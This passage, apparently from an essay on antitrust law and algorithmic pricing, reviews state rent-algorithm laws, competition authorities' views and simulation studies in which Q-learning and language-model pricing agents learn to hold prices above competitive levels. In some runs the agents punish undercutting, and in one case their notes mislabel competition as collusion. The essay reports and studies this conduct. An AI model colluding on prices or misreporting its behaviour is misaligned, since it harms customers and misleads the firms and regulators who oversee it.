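The duty would apply to separately owned software that shares neither a vendor nor data, but mostly to the simplest kind. The booksellers' agents adjust their prices according to profit, so they would probably pass. If sellers replaced their copying rules with learning agents to comply, there would be more agents like the booksellers'. Schwartz says more sophisticated agents that learn to coordinate by themselves remain an open problem for antitrust law.

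Legislators could write a broader duty requiring the bookseller to monitor her agent and correct it if it began to collude. She and the court would then need a way to recognize collusion, which Harrington's research program is meant to provide.

### Approval before launch

A stricter approach would require firms to have an agent certified before letting it set prices or make other market decisions. Customers would not have to pay high prices for months before anyone investigated, and firms would know before launch whether they could use an agent. Certification could cover the booksellers' agents, since it would depend on how an agent behaves rather than on whom its owner deals with.

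Certification would also make Harrington's error rates a bigger problem, because a certifier has to test every firm's agent, while an authority that responds to complaints can concentrate on suspicious markets. If one agent in a hundred were collusive, the rule with a ratio of 16 would refuse about six competitive agents for every collusive one. A refusal harms a firm less than a conviction does, because the firm can adjust the agent and apply again. But allowing repeated attempts would also encourage firms to train agents that only just pass.

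A certificate might not stay accurate for long either, because the agent would keep learning after launch and would meet unfamiliar rivals. The authority could require new tests at intervals or forbid the agent to learn after approval, but a ban on learning would remove much of the reason for buying the agent. Certification might be worth the cost for a few large firms in concentrated markets, but it would be much harder to justify for every bookseller on Amazon.

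### Limits on shared data

Legislators have mostly chosen to restrict shared software and data, which are easier to identify than a collusive strategy. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2024, would have required firms to disclose their use of pricing algorithms and would have presumed an agreement when competitors shared sensitive, non-public data through an algorithm. That presumption would not have applied to the booksellers, who share no such data.

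Most of the activity has been in the states. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted seven state bills on algorithmic price fixing in 2024 and 33 by July 2025, of which 26 concerned rents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Discusses Algorithmic Pricing Bans* (2025) lists San Francisco, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Seattle among the cities that prohibit using algorithms to set rents. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in May 2025.

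Other state laws cover firms that use customers' personal data to set individual prices. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that these laws address unfairness and deception, not coordination between competitors. But if Harrington is right that personalized prices are hard for rivals to monitor, restricting such prices may make collusion slightly easier.

### California's AB 325

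The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), approved in October, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data, confidential or not, to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. It makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting a price that the algorithm recommends.

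The act does not cover agents that share neither a vendor nor data. If the booksellers use different software, they have no common pricing algorithm. A plaintiff might argue that two agents trained by the same general technique share a "methodology", but would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, as they would if both booksellers happened to buy the same product. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that businesses using their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected".

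Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), it originally aimed to prohibit pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version that covered any process using the same or substantially similar data to perform a substantially similar function. That definition might have covered two separate agents monitoring the same public prices. Legislators dropped it, and the final text covers an algorithm only if two or more persons use it.

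The act may have its largest practical effect on how lawsuits begin. Any complaint under California's antitrust law, whether or not it involves software, now only has to make a conspiracy plausible. It does not have to include facts tending to exclude independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, summarize the act as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". The booksellers' customers might find it easier to get past an early motion to dismiss and demand documents, but they would still have to prove an agreement at trial.

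### New York's rent law and its successors

New York's statute covers only residential rents, but its wording departs further from the agreement requirement. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

- collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords who are not under common ownership;
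- analyzing that information by computer, including by training an algorithm on it;
- recommending rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

The statute treats a landlord who sets rents based on such recommendations, "knowingly or with reckless disregard", as having made an unlawful agreement. It keeps the word "agreement" but does not require a plaintiff to show that the landlord agreed with anyone. It also makes vendors liable if they knowingly or recklessly facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing such software.

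Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) describes New York's law, which took effect on December 15, 2025, as the first state law to bar the use of algorithms to set rents. Connecticut followed with a ban on "revenue management devices" for rents. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $100,000 for an individual and $1 million for a corporation. New Jersey's governor signed the Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent Act on July 20, 2026, and DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026) reports that it will take effect on July 1, 2027.

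None of these three laws applies to booksellers. They may apply to landlords whose agents share neither a vendor nor data, depending on what information the agents use. Connecticut restricts tools that use competitor data, so its law would not cover an agent that learned only from its own landlord's records. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law*, one of the New Jersey act's prohibitions applies only if the algorithm processes another owner's "competitively sensitive information". A landlord could argue that a publicly advertised rent is not sensitive.

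A claim is easier to make under New York's text, which does not expressly require that the data be confidential or that a second landlord use the same software. Suppose a landlord's own agent gathers the advertised rents of two competitors, analyzes them and recommends a rent. On a literal reading, the agent performs all three parts of the coordinating function, and a landlord who knowingly follows its recommendation breaks the law, even if no other landlord uses an algorithm.

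A court might hesitate to go that far, because the same reading would cover a landlord who used software to find out what competitors charge and then undercut them. It could avoid this result by holding that software collects data "from" landlords only when they supply it. The word "recommending" may also exclude an agent that sets rents itself without recommending anything to its owner, although such an agent has more control over the rent than the software the statute plainly covers.

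## What competition authorities have concluded, and the case for restraint

Competition authorities have been slower than American state legislators to call for new law. They treat software that carries out an agreement as part of an ordinary cartel. They also accept that independent agents might learn to coordinate, but most have wanted better evidence from real markets before extending the law to cover such coordination.

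### From 2017 to 2026

Staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, wrote an early study, *Algorithms and Collusion*, for a meeting of competition authorities in June 2017. It asked whether authorities should revise the legal concepts of agreement and tacit collusion, and it relied mostly on economic theory. Software helps firms collude by making prices easier to monitor and faster to change, but it can also hinder collusion by leading to new products and differences in firms' costs. The staff thought the effects that help collusion had changed markets more.

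In their model, collusion can last whatever the number of sellers, provided that every price is visible and retaliation is almost immediate. A textbook calculation shows why. Suppose n identical sellers share a monopoly profit M equally in each period. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, after which everyone prices at cost and earns nothing. Keeping the high price is at least as profitable when

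(M/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for a hundred. Daily repricing gives a δ of about 0.9997, which is above the threshold even for a market with more than 3,000 sellers.

The staff warned that real markets may not meet these assumptions, and that firms able to sustain collusion may still fail to start it. In a large market, each seller would rather stay out and let the others collude. The staff knew of no case or investigation involving software that had learned to collude, and of no field evidence on how algorithms affect prices. They therefore found it hard to justify regulation, but wrote that governments might need to revisit the meaning of "agreement" if research showed that algorithms were raising prices significantly. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017), who had worked on the study, wrote that "the jury is still out".

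In a 2017 note to the OECD, which Harrington quotes, the US Justice Department applied existing law and concluded that firms that independently adopt similar software are unlikely to be liable. The department's more recent advice is mainly about data. Morrison Foerster reports that in the third quarter of 2026 a department official told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Like the data limits in the RealPage settlement, this advice would not affect the two booksellers.

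European authorities also concentrated on shared tools. In a 2018 study, the CMA regarded competitors' use of the same pricing software as a more immediate risk than agents that learn to coordinate. It called for regulators to develop ways to audit algorithms in a broader report in 2021. The French and German authorities, in a joint 2019 study, considered existing law sufficient for the situations they had examined, but acknowledged that opaque software can make it hard to attribute anticompetitive conduct to a particular firm. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission warns that firms may be exchanging information unlawfully if they subscribe to a pricing tool that uses sensitive data from their rivals. Such guidelines can explain how the Commission interprets Article 101, but they can't extend it to agents that have no contact with each other.

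In *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for a meeting that December, the OECD's staff still described tacit coordination by self-learning AI as hypothetical, and knew of very few competition cases about AI of any kind. But they paid more attention to responsibility than before. Because an agent may produce a harmful result that nobody intended, they suggested examining whether the firm could have predicted or prevented it, and how the firm designed and supervised the agent.

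That test would distinguish a bookseller who has just installed her agent from one who has watched it match her rival's price increases for two years. But neither the test nor the attribution rules that Brambilla examines would make the coordination itself unlawful.

The CMA has gone further by treating the risk as a practical one. In *AI and collusion*, published on March 4, 2026, it wrote that advanced AI systems told to maximize profits may learn to coordinate without any human intending it. It cited theory, simulations, experiments with language models and a few studies of real markets, but noted that researchers had reached no overall consensus. It advised firms that use language models for pricing to consider testing how the models respond to different prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. The law firm Bristows reports that the CMA also holds a business responsible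 for an AI agent's conduct as it would for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

The CMA now screens markets for algorithmic collusion. It has also extended leniency to firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays informants up to £250,000 for reports of illegal cartels. Leniency and rewards would not help much with the booksellers, because there is no conspiracy for the firms to confess or their employees to report. The CMA (2026) issued another statement on AI agents in November, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain, but it concerned consumer protection.

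| Authority | Year | Agents that coordinate by themselves | Whether the law should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD staff** | 2017 | Possible in theory, with no known case | Perhaps, if research shows that algorithms significantly raise prices |
| **US Justice Department** | 2017 | Independent use of similar software is probably lawful | No change proposed |
| **French and German authorities** | 2019 | Possible, and responsibility may be hard to attribute | Not for the situations they had studied |
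| **European Commission** | 2023 | Guidelines warn mainly about shared tools and data | Guidelines interpret existing law |
| **OECD staff** | 2025 | Still hypothetical | Consider what firms could foresee and control |
| **CMA** | 2026 | Possible, with some supporting evidence but no consensus | No new law requested; other powers may apply |

### Market investigations

The CMA can act on a market that works badly without proving an agreement. In a market investigation, it asks whether features of the market, such as the number of sellers, the visibility of prices, or how firms behave, harm competition, and it can impose remedies if they do. CMA officials wrote in March 2026 that this power may let them remedy coordination without establishing whether firms reached a common understanding. They made the point about predictable agents, but the power would apply equally to agents that learned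 to coordinate, because the CMA would not have to decide what the agents or their owners had in mind.

The OECD's staff listed Iceland and Mexico as having similar powers, and Germany gave its competition authority such a power in 2023. Elsewhere, authorities can often only conduct a market study, which can lead to recommendations or to an ordinary cartel investigation.

A British investigation can end in structural remedies, such as an order to sell part of a business, or behavioral ones, which change how firms act. The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, used both in the cement market in 2014. It found that the three largest producers were coordinating, and it did not have to show that they had agreed to do so. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant, restricted the publication of market data, and banned producers from announcing price increases in general letters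 to their customers.

An order about pricing agents would be harder to design. The OECD's 2017 study describes several possible rules, and each would work poorly for the two booksellers.

- **A minimum time between price changes.** This lets an undercutter profit for longer before its rival can respond. At 10 percent interest, δ falls below the threshold of 1/2 in Harrington's two-price game only if prices stay fixed for more than seven years. With a hundred sellers in the calculation above, 39 days would be enough. The rule could therefore break up coordination in a crowded market but not in a market of two.
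- **Secret discounts.** Rivals could not easily see a price cut, but customers would also find it harder to compare prices.
- **Agents that respond only to average prices.** An agent could not single out a rival for punishment if it knew only the industry average. With two sellers, however, it could work out the rival's price from the average and its own.
- **A price cap.** The staff warned that a cap might give firms an obvious price on which to coordinate, and raise prices in markets that would otherwise be competitive.

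The CMA could instead order each bookseller to test its agent and retrain it if it punished price cuts, as Sethi and Harrington would. The CMA would need a reliable test, but it could adapt the test to one market after studying that market's data, which is easier than writing a rule for the whole economy. Firms would also know what the CMA expected of them from then on. The main weakness is that an investigation can change only future conduct. Customers who have already overpaid get no compensation, and firms pay no fine for having coordinated, so they have little reason to prevent coordination before the CMA investigates.

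### Dominance shared between firms

Article 102 of the EU treaty is another rule that does not require an agreement. It prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position, and two or more independent firms can hold such a position together. On September 3, 2026, the Commission adopted new guidance on the article. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the guidance expands the discussion of collective dominance based on tacit coordination. The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely enforced Article 102 on this basis but thinks enforcement may be justified in some cases, such as when the firms use algorithms.

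This would help against coordinating firms that shut out a newcomer, but less against the booksellers' prices. Holding a dominant position is lawful in itself, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cover conduct that excludes competitors, which the booksellers have not done. To challenge their prices, an authority would have to show that the booksellers were jointly dominant and that the prices were unfairly high. It would then have to say what a fair price was, which is the task Breyer thought courts should avoid.

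### Reviewing mergers before coordination begins

Merger control lets authorities review, and sometimes block, combinations of firms. Authorities ask whether the merged firm could raise prices by itself, and whether the remaining firms would find it easier to collude (coordinated effects). Merger control is the law's main way of dealing with tacit coordination because it can stop a market from becoming concentrated, though it cannot punish firms for watching one another afterwards.

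Authorities traditionally worry most about coordination when a merger would reduce three competitors to two. The OECD's staff suggested in 2017 that authorities might also need to examine mergers that reduce four to three or five to four if algorithms make coordination possible among more firms. Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld, whose work Iacobucci discusses, would also have authorities ask about the software itself, such as whether a merger would give a firm a database that its pricing agent could use to sustain high prices.

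The US merger guidelines of 2023 already treat past coordination, express or tacit, as strong evidence that a market is prone to it. The booksellers' parallel prices could therefore count against a later merger even though they were lawful when the agents set them.

These cases are difficult to win because an authority must predict how several firms will respond to one another in a market that does not yet exist. When an authority worries that the merged firm alone will raise prices, it can study how often customers switch between the two merging firms. There is no equally direct evidence for future coordination. In 2002 an EU court annulled the Commission's decision to block a merger between two British tour operators, Airtours and First Choice. The court required convincing evidence that the remaining firms could monitor one another and deter cheating, and that customers and smaller competitors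 could not undermine the coordination. The Commission has rarely blocked a merger on this ground since.

Pricing software makes some of this easier to prove, because it can record every rival's price and respond within minutes. But the authority would still have to show that the merger makes a difference. If five agents can already coordinate, reducing them to four may not raise prices.

### The case for restraint

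The case for restraint is strongest for fines and damages imposed on firms whose agents learned to coordinate. After nearly a decade of looking, authorities have not found an example of such learned coordination in a real market. The field studies that the CMA cites show that pricing software can be associated with higher prices, but a price increase is not enough to establish whether agents learned to reward and punish each other. Iacobucci notes that the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis doubt that software can overcome the complexity of real markets. Sellers often have different costs, products and customers, so they may not want the same price.

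The benefits of the software are easier to identify. The CMA's officials list lower costs, fewer human errors, and prices that respond quickly to changes in supply and demand. Cheap software can also help a small seller compete with a large one that employs pricing specialists. A rule that makes such software risky would hurt small sellers most, because they are least able to pay for audits and legal advice.

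Punishment also deters only conduct that people can anticipate. If Harrington's bookseller could be fined for an outcome she cannot predict, she might give up her agent or stop it from responding to competitors at all. Customers would then lose the price cuts the agent would have made in response to competitors' cuts. If collusive agents are rare, many of the firms a test identifies will also be innocent, as the calculations with Harrington's likelihood ratio show.

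OECD staff warn in *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) that permissive rules on information sharing may help firms collude, while rules that are too strict can discourage legitimate collaboration.

These are good reasons not to impose liability for every supracompetitive price that software sets, but weaker reasons to leave such markets alone. A market study punishes nobody, and an order to change an agent's future behavior does not depend on whether its owner could have predicted its past behavior.

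### When high prices are the baseline

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Anticompetitive Counterfactuals, and Antitrust Law* (2024), Edward Iacobucci, a law professor at the University of Toronto, argues for restraint from the opposite assumption, that pricing agents will become very good at coordinating. He supports stricter merger review in the short run, while data and good software are still scarce, but expects the case for it to weaken later.

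An authority judges a merger by comparing what would happen with and without it. Suppose five sellers use agents that already hold the price at the monopoly level. Blocking a merger between two of them would not lower the price, but would prevent any savings from combining their warehouses or management. In the calculation above, a merger from five sellers to four lowers the threshold for collusion from 0.8 to 0.75. If δ is 0.77, the merger makes collusion sustainable, but if δ is 0.9997, it was sustainable already.

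Iacobucci considers two reasons why American authorities nevertheless count past coordination against a merger. First, the existing coordination might break down, and a merger would make it more stable. Second, firms might be charging more than the competitive price but less than a monopolist would, and a merger could raise the price further. A price increase does more harm when prices are already high, because it drives away customers who value the product more. With a straight-line demand curve, the second dollar above cost destroys three times as much value as the first. He accepts both reasons today but expects them to weaken as agents learn to prevent price wars and to find the monopoly price.

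He applies the same reasoning to a monopolist that keeps out a newcomer. If the newcomer's agent would only join the monopolist's in charging the monopoly price, customers would gain nothing from the newcomer's entry. A more efficient newcomer could buy the monopolist instead. He makes exceptions for newcomers with much lower costs or better products, and for markets in which agents cannot retaliate quickly. *AI Pricing and the Case for Permissive Competition Law Enforcement* gives the example of a huge defense contract that comes up only every few years. He also thinks competition law should pay more attention to innovation, which a merger can reduce even if it leaves prices unchanged.

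Iacobucci's argument concerns mergers and exclusion and does not propose to legalize price-fixing agreements, but a cartel could try to use it in its own defense. American customers who sue a cartel recover damages based on the difference between what they paid and what they would have paid without it. If independent agents would have charged the same price, the cartel could argue that its agreement cost customers nothing. This could leave customers without damages, but it would not defeat a criminal charge, because agreements to fix prices are illegal per se.

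Iacobucci's advice on mergers is safe only if his forecast is right about most of the economy. Mergers are hard to undo, so if authorities permit a series of them and agents later prove worse at coordinating than he expects, the lost competitors will not return. The CMA's officials cite Keppo and colleagues (2026), who find that having more agents, and more diverse ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. If that holds in real markets, mergers will continue to affect prices.

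His second defense is that authorities may eventually use AI to calculate competitive prices and fine firms that charge more. Mergers would then be harmless because prices would be competitive either way. That is true if the law regulates prices directly, but not if it adopts Harrington's ban on collusive algorithms. A successful ban would make merger control more important, because two separate booksellers would have to compete, while a single merged bookseller could charge a monopoly price without colluding with anyone.

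### The cost of waiting

The argument against restraint is that coordination can become normal while authorities wait, before anyone has measured it. The OECD's staff recognized in 2017 that it was hard to know whether self-learning software was already colluding, since the firms would not have communicated or built any of the arrangements that investigators look for. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that collusion is not happening. The law also helps explain that absence, because customers have little reason to pay to investigate conduct they cannot sue over.

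Delay may also destroy the best evidence. Economists often estimate a cartel's effect by comparing its prices with those before it began, after it ended, or in a similar market without one. If most sellers in every similar market use learning agents, economists will have no such comparison. High prices will look ordinary, and firms will have borrowed money and valued businesses on the assumption that those prices will last. A government would then face more opposition than if it had intervened early.

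This reply justifies collecting information before the booksellers' way of pricing becomes universal, but not fining them today. The OECD's staff recommended starting with market studies, and an authority could use one to record prices and margins in markets where some sellers have adopted learning agents and others have not. It could also require large firms to keep a copy of each version of their agents, so that investigators could later test the version in use when prices began to rise.

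## Whether learning agents coordinate without exchanging messages

Every legal position on the two booksellers assumes something about how learning agents behave when they see only market data. The gap in the law matters little if such agents rarely settle on high prices, but if they do so easily, it could matter wherever a few sellers automate their pricing. Economists have studied the question mainly in simulated markets, where they can ensure the agents exchange no messages. They began with simple software that learns by trial and error, and since 2024 they have increasingly tested language models.

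### Learning by trial and error

The simple agents in Harrington's two-price game, which store eight estimates of the profit a price will bring now and later, use a standard method called Q-learning. After an agent charges price p in state s (the pair of prices from the previous period), it earns a profit π and reaches a new state s′. It then revises one estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

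The learning rate α sets how far one result can move an estimate, δ is the discount factor, and the last term is the agent's estimate for the best price p′ in the new state. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the agent's estimate for a high price is 40 when both firms priced high last time. Both price high again, so the agent earns 4, and the estimate rises to 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (4 + 0.95 × 40), or 40.3. If both keep pricing high, the estimate climbs toward 80, the value of earning 4 every period forever. The agent usually charges the price with the higher estimate, but sometimes it tries the other one.

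In 2018 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues ran pairs of these agents through 1,000 simulated markets, each lasting a million periods. The agents started with estimates that favored the low price in every state. According to Harrington, about 18 percent of the runs ended in competition and more than half in some collusive strategy. Learning to collude took 165,000 periods on average.

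When the agents colluded, they mostly punished an undercutter for one period and then returned to the high price. One period is slightly too short to deter undercutting at the profits in Harrington's table, but the difference is small enough that an agent learning by trial and error could miss it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues used a more realistic market. Two firms sold similar but not identical products, so the dearer one lost some of its customers and kept the rest. Each agent could choose among 15 prices, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the level that a single owner of both firms would earn:

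Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of settings, Δ came out between about 0.7 and 0.9.

High profits alone do not meet economists' definition of collusion, so the researchers also tested whether the agents punished price cuts. After the agents had finished learning, the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both prices climbed back to roughly their earlier levels. Nobody had programmed this response, and it remains the clearest evidence that agents can learn to reward and punish each other through prices alone.

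### Slow learning and matched agents

The most practical objection to these results is the time the agents needed. Completing 165,000 periods would take a firm 115 days if it changed its price every minute, but almost 19 years if it did so every hour. Over those years, costs and demand would shift many times, and the agent would lose money on its experiments. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer add in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that competitors can easily exploit such agents.

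The problem grows quickly with the size of the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers five sellers that each choose from 20 prices and remember three periods. An agent would need estimates for all 20¹⁵ possible price histories, or about 33 billion billion.

A second objection is that both agents in a simulation usually run the same algorithm with the same settings, while real competitors buy different software. The results also depend on which algorithm is used. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews several papers that trace some of the high prices to agents that stop experimenting too early or to the design of the learning rule. If so, prices could stay high without any threat of punishment.

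The booksellers sell identical books, which makes competition harsher than in Calvano's 2020 market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated such a market, where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible combinations. One of the seven, called UCB, is designed to try prices whose payoff is still uncertain. Of the 21 combinations without UCB, 20 ended at or near the competitive price after 10 million periods, but two UCB agents kept prices close to the maximum allowed. Prices were also slow to settle at the competitive level, taking a median of 600,000 periods when neither agent used its rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned.

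On this evidence, if Harrington's booksellers had bought typical older learning software, their agents would probably have ended up competing, so the booksellers would have faced little risk of cartel prosecution.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. German stations must report every price change to a public database, so each can follow its neighbors' prices closely. In places with only two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

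This pattern fits collusion better than the main innocent explanation, which is that the software merely estimated demand more accurately. If that were so, a station should have gained from the software whether or not its nearby competitor also used it.

The study shows that automated pricing can weaken competition between two neighboring stations, but it does not establish that independent agents learned to coordinate. The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. They also could not see the software's rules. Some stations may have used a fixed rule written by a person, which would put them in Ezrachi and Stucke's "predictable agent" scenario. Competing stations may also have bought from the same vendor, in which case a court would ask whether the vendor acted as a hub and whether an agreement among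 the stations formed a rim.

### Agents that arrive already trained

Language models avoid the long training period because they have learned from large amounts of text, including textbooks on pricing. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's group had designed. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its own cost, its recent sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, but did not explain how demand worked or mention that the rival was also a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

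With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. The researchers ran the market 42 times, with two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and one brought total profits close to the monopoly level. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they report that the result holds with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

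The evidence of punishment is less direct than in Calvano's experiment. On average, each agent followed the other's price up and down, and the effect faded over several periods, but ordinary competitors do that too. Fish and colleagues also searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, though 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence that warned against a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. Such warnings can therefore raise prices, but the original plans mentioned price wars so rarely that it is hard to know how much of the original increase they explain.

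Language models may also have an easier way around the problem of who raises the price first. Calvano's agents had to climb from the competitive price by accident. In Lee's experiments, every agent that used Google's Gemini opened at a price of 3.00 and every agent that used Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50, both above what a monopolist would charge in that market. The agents then cut their prices for about 30 periods and mostly stopped. Because they started high, no agent had to raise its price first, and they only had to stop cutting early enough.

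This happens fast enough to matter in business. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, pairs of agents met the test for a stable price after an average of 195 periods. The test required 100 stable periods, so the agents had settled after about 95, or roughly three months for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

### How the wording of instructions changes prices

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 two nearly identical versions of its instructions. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first also warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the second encouraged some risky experiments and noted that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. The first version produced clearly higher prices. When the researchers asked, agents given that version still answered that undercutting increases sales, so the wording had changed which considerations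 they focused on.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect in the same direction. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first version and 29 percent with the second. With the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Its sentence about undercutting was enough to make DeepSeek agents compete, though GPT-4 agents given the same sentence still charged too much.

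Aggressive language in a prompt can also slow coordination. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), two Gemini agents decided how much to produce of two products. When the instructions emphasized efficiency, each agent specialized in a different product after two rounds. When the instructions were about dominating the market and attacking the competitor, the agents had only partly specialized by round five. The test was small, with ten rounds for each wording, and specialization is not always a sign of coordination, since a firm that makes one product more cheaply would concentrate on it anyway. Still, the result suggests that a compliance department that removes warlike phrases from a prompt could speed up coordination.

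The CMA has advised firms to consider telling their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tested this instruction with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without it, two patient agents charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. With it, they charged 29 percent less than the competitive price, which barely covered their costs. Other experiments found a smaller effect or none. A warning in Garra's instructions reduced high prices without eliminating them. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), which is mainly about sanctions, a written prohibition alone did not reduce coordination.

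The wording that raises prices looks harmless. A plaintiff who obtained the bookseller's instructions might find only a request to maximize long-run profit and avoid unprofitable moves, which any manager could give an employee. The bookseller could also try ten versions of the prompt and keep the one that earned the most, and she would then have selected a coordinating agent without meaning to or leaving evidence of intent.

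### Agents with different goals, data or software

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test what happens when the two agents differ. They ran each pairing ten times in Calvano's market, for up to 1,000 periods each time.

| Pair of agents | Average price | Above the competitive price of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
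| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one told to consider only today's profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

The two pairings with a Q-learning agent never reached a stable price. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such pairings prevent coordination entirely, but prices in one of them were as high as they were when one agent lacked data.

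Differences in patience and data clearly reduced prices, as the two-price game would suggest. But in theory, one fully impatient agent should bring prices down to the competitive level, and they stayed 10 percent above it. In the run the paper describes in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65. The demand equation implies that the impatient agent would then have earned the most by charging about $1.55, but it charged $1.60. Some of the increase above the competitive level in these experiments may therefore come from agents that calculate badly.

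These differences may not help the booksellers' customers much. Online prices are public, so each agent would have data about its rival, and few owners would tell an agent to ignore next month's profits. The effect was also smaller with GPT-5-mini agents, whose prices stayed 36 percent above the competitive level when they differed in patience and 42 percent above when they differed in data.

Lee tested a difference that is more likely in practice, where competitors buy tools based on different companies' models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each used the cheapest current model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as the model allowed. The sellers could see the last 20 periods but could not communicate. Lee ran every combination 20 times and measured profit on Calvano's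 scale, shown here as a percentage.

| Models in the market | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
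| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The choice of model greatly affected the results. The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Overall, sellers in mixed markets earned about as much as those in single-model markets. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market raised profits, apparently because Gemini's opening prices were so high that prices stopped falling sooner. The market with one of each model, however, was much closer to competition. Lee warns that most of these individual differences could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons, and that cheap models with little reasoning may behave differently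 from the strongest ones. *Institutional AI*, which Lee also discusses, compared pairs of sellers and likewise found that using different companies' models did not reliably disrupt coordination.

Keppo's results have encouraged the view that diverse software protects customers, but Lee's suggest that this depends on the kind of diversity. Two firms may buy from rival AI companies and still end up with agents that have similar goals, see the same prices and start at a high price. A regulator who counted vendors would miss these similarities.

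In Lee's experiments, the seller that kept prices up often gained the least, so a court that assigned responsibility to the ringleader might single out a firm that had gained less than its followers. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and took a larger share of the profit, and the Gemini sellers seldom responded.

The agents' written notes were also an unreliable record of their behavior. In half of the markets with four DeepSeek sellers, repeated one-cent price cuts brought prices down to about the competitive level. The agents described this result as tacit collusion, just as they did in the markets where prices stayed high, so an investigator who relied on the notes would have accused sellers that were competing.

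### The number of sellers

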